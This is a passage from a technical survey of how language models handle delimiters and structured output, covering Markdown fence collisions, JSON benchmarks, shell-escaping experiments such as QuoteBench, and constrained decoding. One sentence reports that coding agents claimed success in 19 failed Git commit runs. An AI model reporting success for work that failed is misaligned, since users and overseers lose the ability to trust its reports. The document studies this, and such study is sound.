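Six of the seven models still fail almost every time the prompt requires a wrapper, although the last column suggests steady progress. They do better overall because they seldom add a wrapper when the prompt doesn't require one. A third of the prompts require a wrapper, so a model that fails only on those fails on at most about 33% of prompts overall.

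Claude Sonnet 5 did improve, but the improvement is narrow. It chose a safe outer fence 86.1% of the time when the prompt specified three inner backticks, compared with 6.2% for four and 21.1% for five. It seems to have learned to use four backticks rather than one more than the content contains.

Some models can apply the rule once a prompt states it. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 21.3% of its replies across the three hints, and in only 0.7% under the most explicit one. Without a hint, GLM-4.7 failed about as often as Opus 4.5, but hints hardly helped it, and it still failed 97.4% of the time with them. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting in these tests too, so it is unclear whether a model that plans its reply first would choose better.

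To see how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, Lee and Kang searched 1.84 million public conversations for requests for a Markdown document likely to contain code, and kept 248. Across sixteen models, 1.97% of the 3,798 valid replies had a broken boundary. Wrapped replies again failed more often, at 17.5% compared with 0.77% for the rest. The rate for all chat traffic is presumably lower, because most conversations don't ask for such documents.

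In one of these requests, a user wanted a four-slide presentation on bit masks as a Markdown file. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its 95-line reply in a fence of three backticks and used three backticks for the code examples inside. The fence that ended the first example, on line 23, therefore closed the wrapper. The reply told the user to save the file, but a program that extracted the first block got only the opening slide and part of the second, cut off in the middle of its code.

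Lenient parsers did little to hide such mistakes. Lee and Kang passed every valid output from the main grid through the standard Markdown parser and three more lenient ones, then compared the results with the structure the model evidently intended. All four parsers visibly corrupted about 94% of the latent collisions, with rates within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Three programs that extract code blocks from Markdown did even worse, failing to recover the intended code from nearly all of the collisions.

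The comparison also showed that the benchmark's scoring misses some failures. Of the outputs that Lee and Kang had scored as correct, 12.1% came out corrupted. All of these contained raw fences inside a block, where the balance check can pass a document that a Markdown parser interprets differently.

### Python quotation marks and JSON brackets

If symmetric delimiters cause the trouble, it should also appear outside Markdown. Python marks the description at the top of a function, called a docstring, with three quotation marks at each end. Lee and Kang asked for functions whose docstrings mention that delimiter. Written carelessly, such a function does not parse:

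```
def area(r):
    """Put text between """ marks."""
```

The string ends at the second set of quotation marks, and Python rejects what follows. Escaping the inner marks or enclosing the docstring in three single quotation marks would fix this.

The three smallest models produced code that parsed 97.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the two mid-sized models and 31.7% for the four largest. Two of the largest, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored zero. Two variants of the task gave the same order with smaller gaps. Each single-model figure comes from only 15 prompts, and the results vary widely. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80% on the basic task, 20% when the docstring had to mention both styles of triple quotation mark, and 93.3% when it had to contain an example with its own docstring.

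Lee and Kang checked only whether the code parsed, so a model that ignored the instruction and left the delimiter out would pass. The larger models may have failed more often because they followed the instruction more often, so these results don't show that small models handle quotation marks better. The test does show that greater size doesn't protect a model from this error.

The JSON test used the same number of prompts and varied only the depth, which was one or two levels, three or four, or at least five. Every document parsed, for both the nine original models and the seven newer ones. This fits the idea that brackets are easier than symmetric delimiters. But the prompts did not supply a schema or ask for strings that contain quotation marks, JSON's own symmetric delimiter. A model that succeeded 45 times out of 45 could also still have a true failure rate of several percent.

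### How often whole documents fail

*StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark of structured output, gave much lower scores than later ones. It tested models on 2,035 examples in 18 formats, including JSON, web pages and diagrams. OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading model at the time, averaged 75.58 out of 100. Syntax makes up only a fifth of the score, so this average does not mean that a quarter of outputs failed to parse. For text formats such as JSON, the rest of the score depends on whether the expected fields are present. For visual formats, it depends mostly on whether another model finds what the task called for in the rendered image. Every model scored above 95 at writing Markdown and HTML from a description and below 50 at writing diagrams in the Mermaid language.

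*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes kinds of failure. The researchers gave 21 models a source text, a question and a JSON schema, and scored the answers against reference values that people wrote and a model checked. The sources were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 scanned or typeset pages and 115 meetings. The models received transcripts of the pages and meetings, so the scores don't depend on how well a model reads images or recognizes speech. The schemas are small, with a median of four or five properties, and most have lists of objects or at least three levels.

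On the Wikipedia passages, six of the 21 models produced no invalid JSON, and 19 produced it less than 2% of the time. GPT-OSS 20B, a relatively small open model from OpenAI, produced it 13.2% of the time. Schema violations were somewhat more common. The median model matched the schema in 97.5% of records and GPT-5.4 in 99.97%, but GPT-OSS 20B matched it in only 85.8%.

Wrong values were a much larger problem. The best model gave exactly the right value for 83.0% of fields on the passages, 67.2% on the pages and 23.7% on the meetings. In one record, the source gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote 25 to 35, an error that no schema check would detect.

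However, these accuracy figures also reflect strict matching and broken structure. Singh and colleagues require an exact match, so "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American", and a list in a different order loses points even if every item is right. They also give no credit for any value in an answer that breaks the schema. GPT-OSS 20B scored 69.3% on the passages, and roughly 14 of the 31 points it lost therefore come from broken structure. GPT-5.4 scored 82.5% and almost never broke the schema, so nearly all its lost points come from wrong values or the strict matching.

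Neither benchmark was designed to measure the effect of depth. *DeepJSONEval* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies its tasks by depth. A model receives a text, such as a product description or a patient record, and must fill in a schema with three to seven levels and an average of 17.5 properties. The full set has 2,100 items, and the published scores cover 525 of them. An answer gets credit for syntax if it parses and matches the schema.

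| Model | Syntax, 3–4 levels | Syntax, 5–7 levels | Fully correct, 3–4 levels | Fully correct, 5–7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 98.6% | 69.5% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 96.4% | 70.7% | 49.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 90.6% | 64.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.0% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 42.7% |

All twelve models did worse on the deeper schemas, by 1.4 to 13.3 points on syntax and 9.5 to 25.6 points on complete correctness. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the syntax check on five of 361 deep documents, while Qwen3 32B failed on 59.

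One faulty output from the deeper group shows how few of the errors involve brackets. Asked to describe a fitness band, the model wrote its memory as the string "4 GB" where the schema required a number, included two sections twice, listed "personal wellness hub" as an installed app and left out one of three sensors. A schema check would catch the string but not the nonexistent app.

### What enforcing the schema changed

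Many services that run models can enforce a schema during generation as well as include it in the prompt. Singh and colleagues used three models to compare the two approaches on the 115 meeting transcripts.

| Model | Valid answers, schema in prompt | Valid answers, schema also enforced | Correct values, schema in prompt | Correct values, schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
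| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Enforcement did not bring the share of valid answers close to 100% for any of the three models, as it should have, and GPT-5.4's share fell. Singh and colleagues don't explain the remaining failures. One possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, since enforcement cannot complete a document that the limit cuts off. GPT-5.4's drop amounts to about seven transcripts, too few to conclude that enforcement generally hurts that model.

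In a larger comparison, *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) tested 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o for reference. The models had to turn office emails, such as a request to borrow equipment, into JSON objects with about five to ten keys and two to four levels. There are five kinds of email, with 199 tests each. Tenckhoff and colleagues also tried deeper schemas but dropped them because GPT-4o, which they used to write the test emails, often left out details that the JSON contained.

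They compared five settings. "JSON mode" here means that the software requires JSON but does not enforce a particular schema.

| Setting | Fully correct documents | Wrong values or extra fields | Missing fields or values | Failed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON mode, no schema in the prompt | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Schema and example in the prompt only | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
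| Schema and example in the prompt, plus JSON mode | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Schema enforced but not in the prompt | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Schema and example in the prompt, schema also enforced | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

The two middle columns count individual errors, and one document can have several. If the totals cover the 22 open models, each setting has 21,890 documents. In that case, the failure rate falls from about 7% with the prompt alone to less than 0.1% with the schema also enforced. Most failures with the prompt alone came from the Phi-3 family of small models, so the gain for other models is smaller than the gain in the totals.

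With enforcement, the number of fully correct documents fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646, while wrong values and extra fields rose by almost half. Part of that rise comes from how errors are counted, because a document that fails completely has no values to mark as wrong. But DeepSeek-R1 14B almost never failed completely even with the prompt alone, and its fully correct documents still dropped from 433 to 364. Even with enforcement, a program that reads the output would have to check the values.

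### Separating depth, length, fields and strings

The results appear to conflict partly because the studies define success differently. Lee and Kang extracted the code block from each reply and checked only whether it parsed. Zhou and colleagues also require the output to match a schema, so a number in quotation marks fails even if every bracket is in place. Tenckhoff and colleagues found that a small Phi-3 model often surrounded its JSON with other text. They tried to extract the object before counting a failure, whereas a stricter harness would reject the whole reply.

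The documents themselves also differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Depth | Length of the source text | Number of fields | Content of strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kang, JSON test | varied, from one to five or more levels | no source text beyond the task | left to the model | left to the model |
| Singh and colleagues | mixed, mostly lists of objects or three or more levels | differs by source, averaging 527 to 7,373 tokens | median of four or five | differs by source |
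| Zhou and colleagues | varied, from three to seven levels | prompts longer for deeper schemas | 17.5 on average | mixed |
| Tenckhoff and colleagues | two to four levels, by task | short emails | about five to ten, rising with depth | differs by task |

Only the JSON test in LatentMD varies depth by itself, and depth caused no parse failures there. The decline that Zhou and colleagues report can't be attributed to depth alone, because their deeper tasks also had longer prompts. The email tasks have the same problem, since the simplest has five keys on two levels and the hardest has about ten on four. These experiments give little reason to think that models mismatch JSON brackets at the depths tested, though depth may still make it harder to put the right value in the right place.

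The effect of length is harder to judge. Accuracy on Laber and colleagues' random bracket strings fell with length, but real JSON offers a model more cues. GPT-5.4 matched the schema on 99.9% of the Wikipedia passages, 92.0% of the pages and 86.9% of the meetings. The meetings are by far the longest texts, averaging 7,373 tokens. But the pages average 527 tokens against 919 for the passages, and GPT-5.4 still failed on more of them. Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B matched the schema on 99.1% of the meetings, at least as often as on the passages, so a long source text does not always damage the structure. Harder schemas may explain part of GPT-5.4's decline, since their share rises from 61% for the passages to 88% for the pages and 98% for the meetings.

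All these figures describe the length of the source, not of the answer. A model that copies three facts from a long transcript writes only a short document. Writing a long record takes more tokens, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake, but none of the studies varies the length of the answer separately.

Researchers have also done little testing of how the number of fields affects reliability. One schema in the ExtractBench benchmark has 369 fields. If each field had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the schema, about 31% of documents that size would fail, compared with about 2% of documents with 17 fields. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why good results on small schemas don't establish how well a model will do on large ones.

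The largest gap in the JSON tests is string content. The LatentMD results for Markdown and Python show how much damage a delimiter inside the content can do, but none of the four JSON tests deliberately puts quotation marks, backslashes or code into strings. A few such strings may have occurred by chance, since 13 of the 209 pages in Singh and colleagues' set contain typeset mathematics, which transcripts often write with backslashes. Those pages are too few to explain most of the failures on pages, and they have no separate failure rate.

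The perfect JSON results therefore show only that the models matched brackets correctly in documents whose strings they chose themselves. These results are poor evidence of how reliably models write tool calls that contain a program or a shell command, where quotation marks and backslashes are common. A fair test would keep the schema and answer length fixed and change only the strings and the number of layers around them.

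## Experiments on shell commands that pass through several parsers

QuoteBench, published in August 2026, deliberately puts quotation marks and backslashes into its tasks, unlike the JSON benchmarks. A model must complete each of the 56 tasks with a single Bash command. To choose the tasks, Li and colleagues studied 86 incidents from their own sessions with coding agents and screened 412 public reports, of which they kept 17.

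The tasks fall into 14 families, such as writing a file, handling files with awkward names, recording a Git commit message and sending a command to a simulated second machine. Each family has one harmless version and three with hazardous characters. A program checks the final state, such as the exact bytes of a file or the arguments another program received, so any command that produces the right result passes. Li and colleagues tested these checks by corrupting correct results in 197 ways, and the checks rejected all the corrupted results.

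### The write-file task

One version of the write-file task asks for a file called `out.txt` that contains exactly this text and a final newline:

```
back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%
```

The obvious command puts the text in double quotes:

```
echo "back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%" > out.txt
```

Bash runs both `date` and `pwd`, which prints the current directory. The quotation mark before `double` ends the string and the one after it starts another, so both marks disappear. The file ends up with something like this, and Bash reports success:

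```
back\slash and Wed Aug  5 10:12:44 UTC 2026 here
'single' double /tmp/task 100%
```

Single quotes avoid the problem, because Bash treats everything inside them literally until the next single quote:

```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and `date` here
'\''single'\'' "double" $(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
```

Each `'\''` ends the string, adds a literal single quote and starts the string again.

This command is correct if Bash receives it directly. But agents often work on remote machines or in containers, where the command may sit inside double quotes in another command, as in `ssh host "..."`. Li and colleagues imitate this by pasting the model's command, unescaped, between the quotation marks of `bash -c ""`. The outer shell treats single quotes inside a double-quoted string as ordinary characters, so the backticks, the dollar sign and the double quotation marks regain their special meaning. The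 outer shell runs `date` and `pwd`, removes the quotation marks around `double`, and passes the inner shell a command that writes the same damaged file as before.

A command written for this path needs five more backslashes:

```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and \`date\` here
'\''single'\'' \"double\" \$(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
```

The outer shell removes the five backslashes, so the inner shell receives the correct command. But if Bash receives this version directly, the five backslashes end up in the file.

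### Separating the parser's damage from the model's response

Li and colleagues gave each model every task under two prompts that differ in one sentence. One prompt says that Bash will receive the reply unchanged. The other says that the reply will go inside double quotes in an outer command, but gives no advice about escaping. The researchers then ran every stored reply on both paths, which gives four results:

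| | Direct path | Through the added parser |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt describes the direct path | RR | RN |
| Prompt describes the added parser | NR | NN |

The first letter stands for the prompt and the second for the path (R for "raw", N for "nested"). An ordinary benchmark has only RR or NN, because its prompt matches its path. On a single task each result is 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. Subtracting RN from the difference between NN and RR, and adding it back, gives

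NN − RR = (RN − RR) + (NN − RN)

The equation holds for every task, so it also holds for the averages. RN − RR compares the same command on two paths, so only the added parser can account for the difference, which Li and colleagues call the transport damage. NN − RN compares commands written under different prompts on the same path. Li and colleagues call this difference compensation because it reflects how far a model changes its command to suit the parser.

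GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, passed 53 tasks in RR, 17 in RN and 51 in NN. It lost 36 tasks (64.3 percentage points) from RR to RN and regained 34 (60.7 points) from RN to NN, for a net loss of 2 (3.6 points). The extra parser breaks most of the commands the model writes without knowing about it, but this effect is hidden if only the two matched scores, RR and NN, are compared.

The damage figure is more reliable than the compensation figure, which depends on two separately generated replies per task. Li and colleagues generated two more sets of replies to measure the variation. Damage changed by at most 7.1 points for any model and compensation by at most 12.5, and no model's compensation switched sign.

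### The loss from one unescaped parser

The main comparison covers eight models at their default settings.

| Model | RR | RN | Damage (RN − RR) | NN | Compensation (NN − RN) | NR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.6% | 30.4% | −64.3 | 91.1% | +60.7 | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 28.6% | −71.4 | 89.3% | +60.7 | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 30.4% | −66.1 | 89.3% | +58.9 | 42.9% |
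| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 25.0% | −73.2 | 80.4% | +55.4 | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 28.6% | −67.9 | 58.9% | +30.4 | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 26.8% | −64.3 | 57.1% | +30.4 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7% | 30.4% | −55.4 | 30.4% | 0.0 | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 19.6% | −58.9 | 14.3% | −5.4 | 80.4% |

Adding a parser lowered every model's score by 55.4 to 73.2 points. Of the 415 commands that worked directly, 292 failed with the added parser. Hazardous characters explain only part of the drop, since scores on the harmless versions alone fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points. Models also use double quotes and dollar signs in ordinary commands.

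The wrapper is artificial, but Li and colleagues also sent the stored commands through a real `ssh` connection. The loss was the same as with the artificial wrapper for seven models and differed by one task for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The path can also change which model looks better. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed one more task than GPT-5.6-sol on the direct path, but 18 fewer in NN. Four other pairs of models also switched order, though each pair was only one task apart on at least one path.

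### Which models adapted

Six of the eight models did much better when the prompt mentioned the parser. The NR column confirms that they changed their commands, because the same replies lost 28.6 to 64.3 points on the direct path, where the extra escaping does harm. The scores of Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite hardly changed, so these two models seem to have written much the same commands under both prompts.

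Li and colleagues used a second wrapper, with single quotes, to test whether the six models adapted to the wrapper in the prompt or just escaped more of everything. When the prompt had the single-quoted wrapper, GPT-5.6-sol passed 53 of 56 tasks if its replies went through that wrapper, but only 10 if the same replies went through the double-quoted one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern, while the prompt made no overall difference for Qwen3.5-27B.

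Models adapted best where the quoting problem is obvious. Averaged over the models, compensation was 50.0 points for writing JSON and 46.9 points for replacing text with `sed`, but only 15.6 points for counting matching lines. For finding files by pattern, the result was 12.5 points worse with the disclosure than without it.

Explicit advice on escaping helped some of the weaker models more than the strongest ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 32 tasks to 46 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 25 to 32, while GPT-5.6-sol fell from 54 to 49. Most of the other changes were seven points or less, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Only Sonnet's gain clearly exceeds that variation.

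Many models let the user choose how much effort they spend on reasoning. Li and colleagues ran both prompts at each available setting:

| Model | NN, lowest setting | NN, highest setting | RN, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 94.6% | 28.6–33.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 98.2% | 28.6–32.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.4% | 100.0% | 30.4–33.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 91.1% | 98.2% | 28.6–32.1% |
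| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.1% | 91.1% | 25.0–26.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.1% | 62.5% | 23.2–25.0% |

More reasoning can help a great deal when the model knows about the parser. Claude Opus 4.8 improved most, although its average output grew from 835 tokens per task to 6,960. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which was tested here only with the prompt that mentions the parser, scored lower at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. No amount of reasoning made much difference to RN. This is expected, because a model that escaped its command for a parser the prompt didn't mention would usually break the command on the direct path.

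GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 also passed all 56 tasks, each at its highest or second-highest available setting. These results are the best of several single runs, so they slightly overstate the models' performance, but they show that every task can be solved through the added parser.

The models had probably not memorized the answers. On 42 unpublished tasks, all hazardous, the parser lowered GPT-5.6-sol's score by 73.8 points, and the disclosure raised it by 78.6. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 76.2 points and rose by only 26.2 with the disclosure.

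### Tool calls and JSON strings

In a separate experiment with six models, Li and colleagues compared raw replies with tool calls. They extracted the command from each tool call and ran it on the direct path, so the only difference was how the model had expressed the command.

| Model | Raw reply | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 97.1% |
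| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 85.7% |

Five of the six models did slightly worse with tool calls, but none of the differences is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording. Any true effect is far smaller than the loss from the unescaped shell.

Pasting commands into a JSON string without escaping them causes about as many failures as the unescaped shell. When Li and colleagues did this with GPT-5.5's stored commands, for example, its score fell from 56 tasks to 19. Many of the results were not valid JSON, so a harness would at least detect those failures.

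### Failures that basic checks miss

In the comparison of raw replies and tool calls, up to 47% of the failures returned no error code. These made up only about 1% of all runs, because every command ran on the direct path, where failures are uncommon.

ShellCheck, a program that checks shell scripts for mistakes without running them, did not help much either. It flagged 34.6% of the commands that failed only because of the added parser and 11.4% of those that still worked with it. ShellCheck analyzed the commands as the models wrote them, and in that form they were correct. To find the fault, a checker has to account for the other shell that parses the command first.

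### Why escaping or a temporary script restores the result

A harness can pass the model's command to the inner shell unchanged in two simple ways. It can escape the command before putting it inside the outer one, adding exactly the characters that the outer shell will remove. Or it can save the command in a temporary file and have Bash run the file. The outer command then contains only a file name, so no extra parser reads the model's text.

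The temporary script and correct escaping both matched the direct path on all 448 stored commands. The temporary script also matched it on another 126 commands from unpublished tasks. For the weaker models, either method works far better than telling them about the parser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 78.6% of tasks with correct escaping, compared with 14.3% when the model had to account for the parser on its own.

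However, a harness that escapes commands should not also tell the model about the outer shell. Escaping already keeps that shell from changing the command, so any backslashes the model adds for it stay in the command. The results would resemble the NR column, where the six models that adapted scored between 33.9% and 67.9%.

Escaping also works only for a layer that the harness adds itself. If a build service adds the shell later, or the model writes the `ssh` command, the harness may be unable to escape the text. A temporary script can still work, but something has to create the file on the right machine and delete it afterwards.

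Li and colleagues also tried replacing the shell command with structured operations, in which the model fills in fields such as a file's content. Two models, given 18 tasks each, passed 25 of 36 this way, compared with 35 of 36 with Bash. The instructions put markers around the text, and the models' most common mistake was to copy those markers into the content. The pilot was too small to show much about structured tools in general, but it shows that a model can corrupt text even without having to escape it for a shell.

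### How far QuoteBench's results apply

QuoteBench gives a model one attempt at each task, whereas a working agent can read an error message and try again. Li and colleagues chose the families to cover known problems and weighted them equally, so the scores don't measure how often commands fail in practice. Of the 17 public incidents they kept, five involved a second parser. The benchmark leaves out PowerShell and the Windows command prompt, and the models tested were those available in July 2026.

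The experiment also provides little evidence about greater escape depth, because it only compares paths with and without one added shell. Two of the 14 families already include a second shell, so the added one is their third, but these families have only eight tasks per model.

### Calls from working agents

A later study, *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), provides some of the missing figures on ordinary use. It covers 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows for six developers at one company. The researchers sent the recorded text through the same path again, but replaced the final program with one that only reported what it received. If the text had changed, they used the receiving program's own parser to check whether its meaning had changed too.

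The path altered 1,199 calls, which is 10.0% of the calls with risky features such as embedded code, backslash pairs or great length, and about 2.5% of all calls. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of its risky calls. The cause is the Windows version of Bash, which merges pairs of backslashes and cuts off an argument after about 8,000 characters. Of the 663 calls that ran with merged backslashes, 535 produced no error message.

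The Linux results are much better. In 161,214 Codex calls from outside developers, every command reached Bash as the model wrote it, because Codex passes the command to the shell as a separate argument. Problems arose only in harnesses that process the text first. Terminus-2, for instance, types commands into an interactive Bash session, where a tab triggers automatic completion and an exclamation mark can recall an earlier command. In public runs of Terminus-2 and a related agent, 245 batches of typed text contained one of these hazards, and 186 of those batches were changed.

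QuoteBench's large losses occur when a harness passes commands through an extra shell without escaping them, but a well-built harness on Linux doesn't add that shell.

Yang and colleagues also traced the 426 calls that ended in a Bash or Python parse error. They attributed 306 to the path, 84 to the model and 36 to another interpreter that the command had started. The model's errors amount to less than 0.2% of all calls. But 253 of the 306 path errors came from the length limit, which is unrelated to escaping. The researchers also treat the model's command as correct by definition, so a command that parses but contains the wrong text does not count as an error.

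Agents handled altered calls poorly, partly because the error message seemed to refer to their own text. In one test on Windows, 13 models each tried three times to make a Git commit with quotation marks in the message. All of them wrote a correct command, but PowerShell removed or misread the quotation marks, and only one of the 39 runs recorded the intended message. In 19 of the failed runs, the agent reported success.

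### When two parsers alter the same command

On Windows, a command can lose quotation marks at two stages. If a harness appends the model's command to the line that starts PowerShell 5.1, PowerShell removes some of the quotation marks as it reads that line. It can remove more when it passes arguments to another program.

Yang and colleagues collected 69 failures that this path had caused and reran the recorded commands with parts of the path repaired. Repairing only the first step fixed 31 failures, repairing only the second fixed none, and repairing both fixed all 69. The second repair did not help on its own because the first step had already stripped the quotation marks. In the 38 failures that needed both repairs, the second fault became visible only after the first was repaired.

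The researchers tested QuoteBench's remedies on these paths, along with their own tool, INTACT, which repairs each step known to alter commands. Three models each attempted 67 hazardous tasks, 201 in total.

| Path | No repair | Temporary file | Path disclosed to the model | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's Bash on Windows | 109 | 125 | 112 | 125 |
| PowerShell, one faulty step | 104 | 103 | 85 | 129 |
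| PowerShell, two faulty steps | 26 | 103 | 25 | 127 |

A temporary file is enough when the only fault is in how the command reaches the shell. On the path with two faulty steps, it removes only the first, and the score rises to about that of the path with one faulty step. PowerShell still mishandles the arguments after reading the file. QuoteBench's perfect recovery therefore depends on there being only one fault, in a step that the temporary file bypasses.

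Disclosure did not help here, and it did harm on one path, where one model began joining its commands with `&&`, which PowerShell 5.1 does not accept. However, all three were older open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, and QuoteBench's weaker models didn't benefit from disclosure either. Recent large models might well do better.

### JSON arguments and encoded files

A tool's design can add an unnecessary layer of escaping. Microsoft's *Don't rewrite your CLI for agents* (2026) describes a test of two versions of a command-line program for setting up web services. One takes more than 30 values as separate options, and the other takes them as a single JSON object, which has to pass through the shell. Five models made five attempts with each version.

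All 25 attempts with separate options succeeded, compared with 20 with JSON. The three stronger models eventually got the JSON right after many retries. Across the five models, JSON cost 4 to 11 times as much as separate options. In its three failed attempts, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote correct JSON content but never got it past the shell.

Most of those runs used PowerShell. When Microsoft repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Bash, JSON cost one and a half times as much as separate options, down from nine times. PowerShell's treatment of quotation marks, which Yang and colleagues studied, probably explains much of this difference. The test has only one scenario, and the JSON version also required an extra command to look up the schema, so the exact ratios may not apply to other tools.

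Phone agents face a similar chain when they control an Android device from a computer, because one shell may read the command on the computer and another reads it on the phone. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave such agents ready-made tools for common operations, such as writing files and querying databases. The tools substantially improved agents with weaker models but did not consistently help those with stronger ones. This resembles QuoteBench's division between models that adapt to an extra parser and models that don't, although the tools also save work unrelated to quoting.

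Some agents avoid the problem by encoding the text. Base64 uses only letters, digits and a few symbols that shells don't treat as special inside quotation marks, so the encoded text passes through any number of shells unchanged. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other agents, describes an agent that writes all its files this way. It scored highest on a set of command-line tasks, but it had several other features, and nobody has measured how much the encoding contributed.

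None of these experiments increases escape depth one layer at a time. QuoteBench adds a single shell, and in the Windows path cases with two faulty steps, each step follows different rules. So there is still no measurement of how accuracy changes as each added layer doubles the backslashes, and we can't tell whether a model that reliably handles one extra shell would handle three.

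## How constrained decoding works and what it guarantees

In constrained decoding, the software that runs the model enforces some of the syntax rules, so the model doesn't have to follow them all on its own. Brackets and required fields are easy to enforce, but quotation marks and backslashes are harder because a string may contain almost anything.

### The masking loop

An engine, the program that applies the constraint, works in a loop:

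1. Before generation starts, it compiles a schema or grammar into a parser that can read text piece by piece.
2. Before each token, it works out which tokens could come next. A token qualifies if at least one legal document begins with the text so far plus that token. The resulting yes-or-no list for the whole vocabulary is the mask.
3. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token. As Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, explain, the engine sets the scores of the forbidden tokens to −∞, which gives them a probability of zero. The other probabilities rise in proportion until they add up to one.
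4. The software samples a token from these new probabilities, and the parser reads it and moves on.
5. The loop stops at the end marker, which the mask allows only after a complete document.

Let *p*(*v* | *u*) be the model's probability for token *v* after text *u*. The masked probability is

*q*(*v* | *u*) = *p*(*v* | *u*) / *Z*(*u*) if *v* is allowed, and 0 otherwise,

where *Z*(*u*) is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, note that *Z* has to be above zero, since otherwise there is nothing to sample.

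Suppose a schema requires an object with one true-or-false field, `ok`, and the grammar permits no spaces. With invented probabilities, and leaving out very unlikely tokens, a run might go like this:

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Allowed | *Z* | Masked probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 0.60, `{"` 0.30, `{` 0.10 | `{"`, `{` | 0.40 | `{"` 0.75, `{` 0.25 |
| `{"` | `ok` 0.90, `status` 0.10 | `ok` | 0.90 | `ok` 1 |
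| `{"ok` | `":` 0.95, `"` 0.05 | both | 1.00 | unchanged |
| `{"ok":` | `true` 0.45, `"yes"` 0.40, `false` 0.15 | `true`, `false` | 0.60 | `true` 0.75, `false` 0.25 |
| `{"ok":true` | `}` 0.80, `,` 0.20 | `}` | 0.80 | `}` 1 |
| `{"ok":true}` | end 0.70, newline 0.30 | end | 0.70 | end 1 |

The mask raises the probability that the model writes exactly this sequence of tokens from 6.5% to 53%, which is 6.5% divided by the product of the *Z* values.

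### Parsers, and tokens that cross boundaries

A finite automaton can handle any schema that limits the depth of nesting. For the object above, it needs 16 states, one for each distinct position in the text. A recursive schema has no such limit. For example, a comment may contain a list of replies, each of which is a comment that can have its own replies. Enforcing a recursive schema requires a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack. The automaton saves its place on the stack when a reply begins and returns to it when the reply ends.

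Outlines, an early engine, turns a schema into a regular expression, which describes a finite automaton. It can therefore enforce a recursive schema only down to a fixed depth. XGrammar uses a pushdown automaton. Its successor, XGrammar-2, and llguidance, the engine behind Microsoft's Guidance library, use an Earley parser, which tracks every reading of the text that is still possible. Li, Dong and colleagues switched to an Earley parser in XGrammar-2 because the number of pushdown states can grow exponentially when the text so far fits several rules at once.

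Tokens complicate this because some contain only part of a grammar symbol. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language with the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. After a model has written `bv`, the parser does not yet have a complete operator. A separate component, the lexer, reads characters and tracks which operators `bv` could still become.

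Other tokens contain several symbols. Inside a string, the token `"}]` would end the string, the object around it and the array around that. It is legal only if the stack holds an object inside an array and the object has all its required fields. *XGrammar* (2024) checks most tokens in advance and stores the results, because whether those tokens are legal depends only on the current grammar rule. During generation, it checks only the remaining, context-dependent tokens against the stack.

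llguidance instead computes the mask afresh at each step. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If nothing legal can start with `]`, the engine skips that whole branch.

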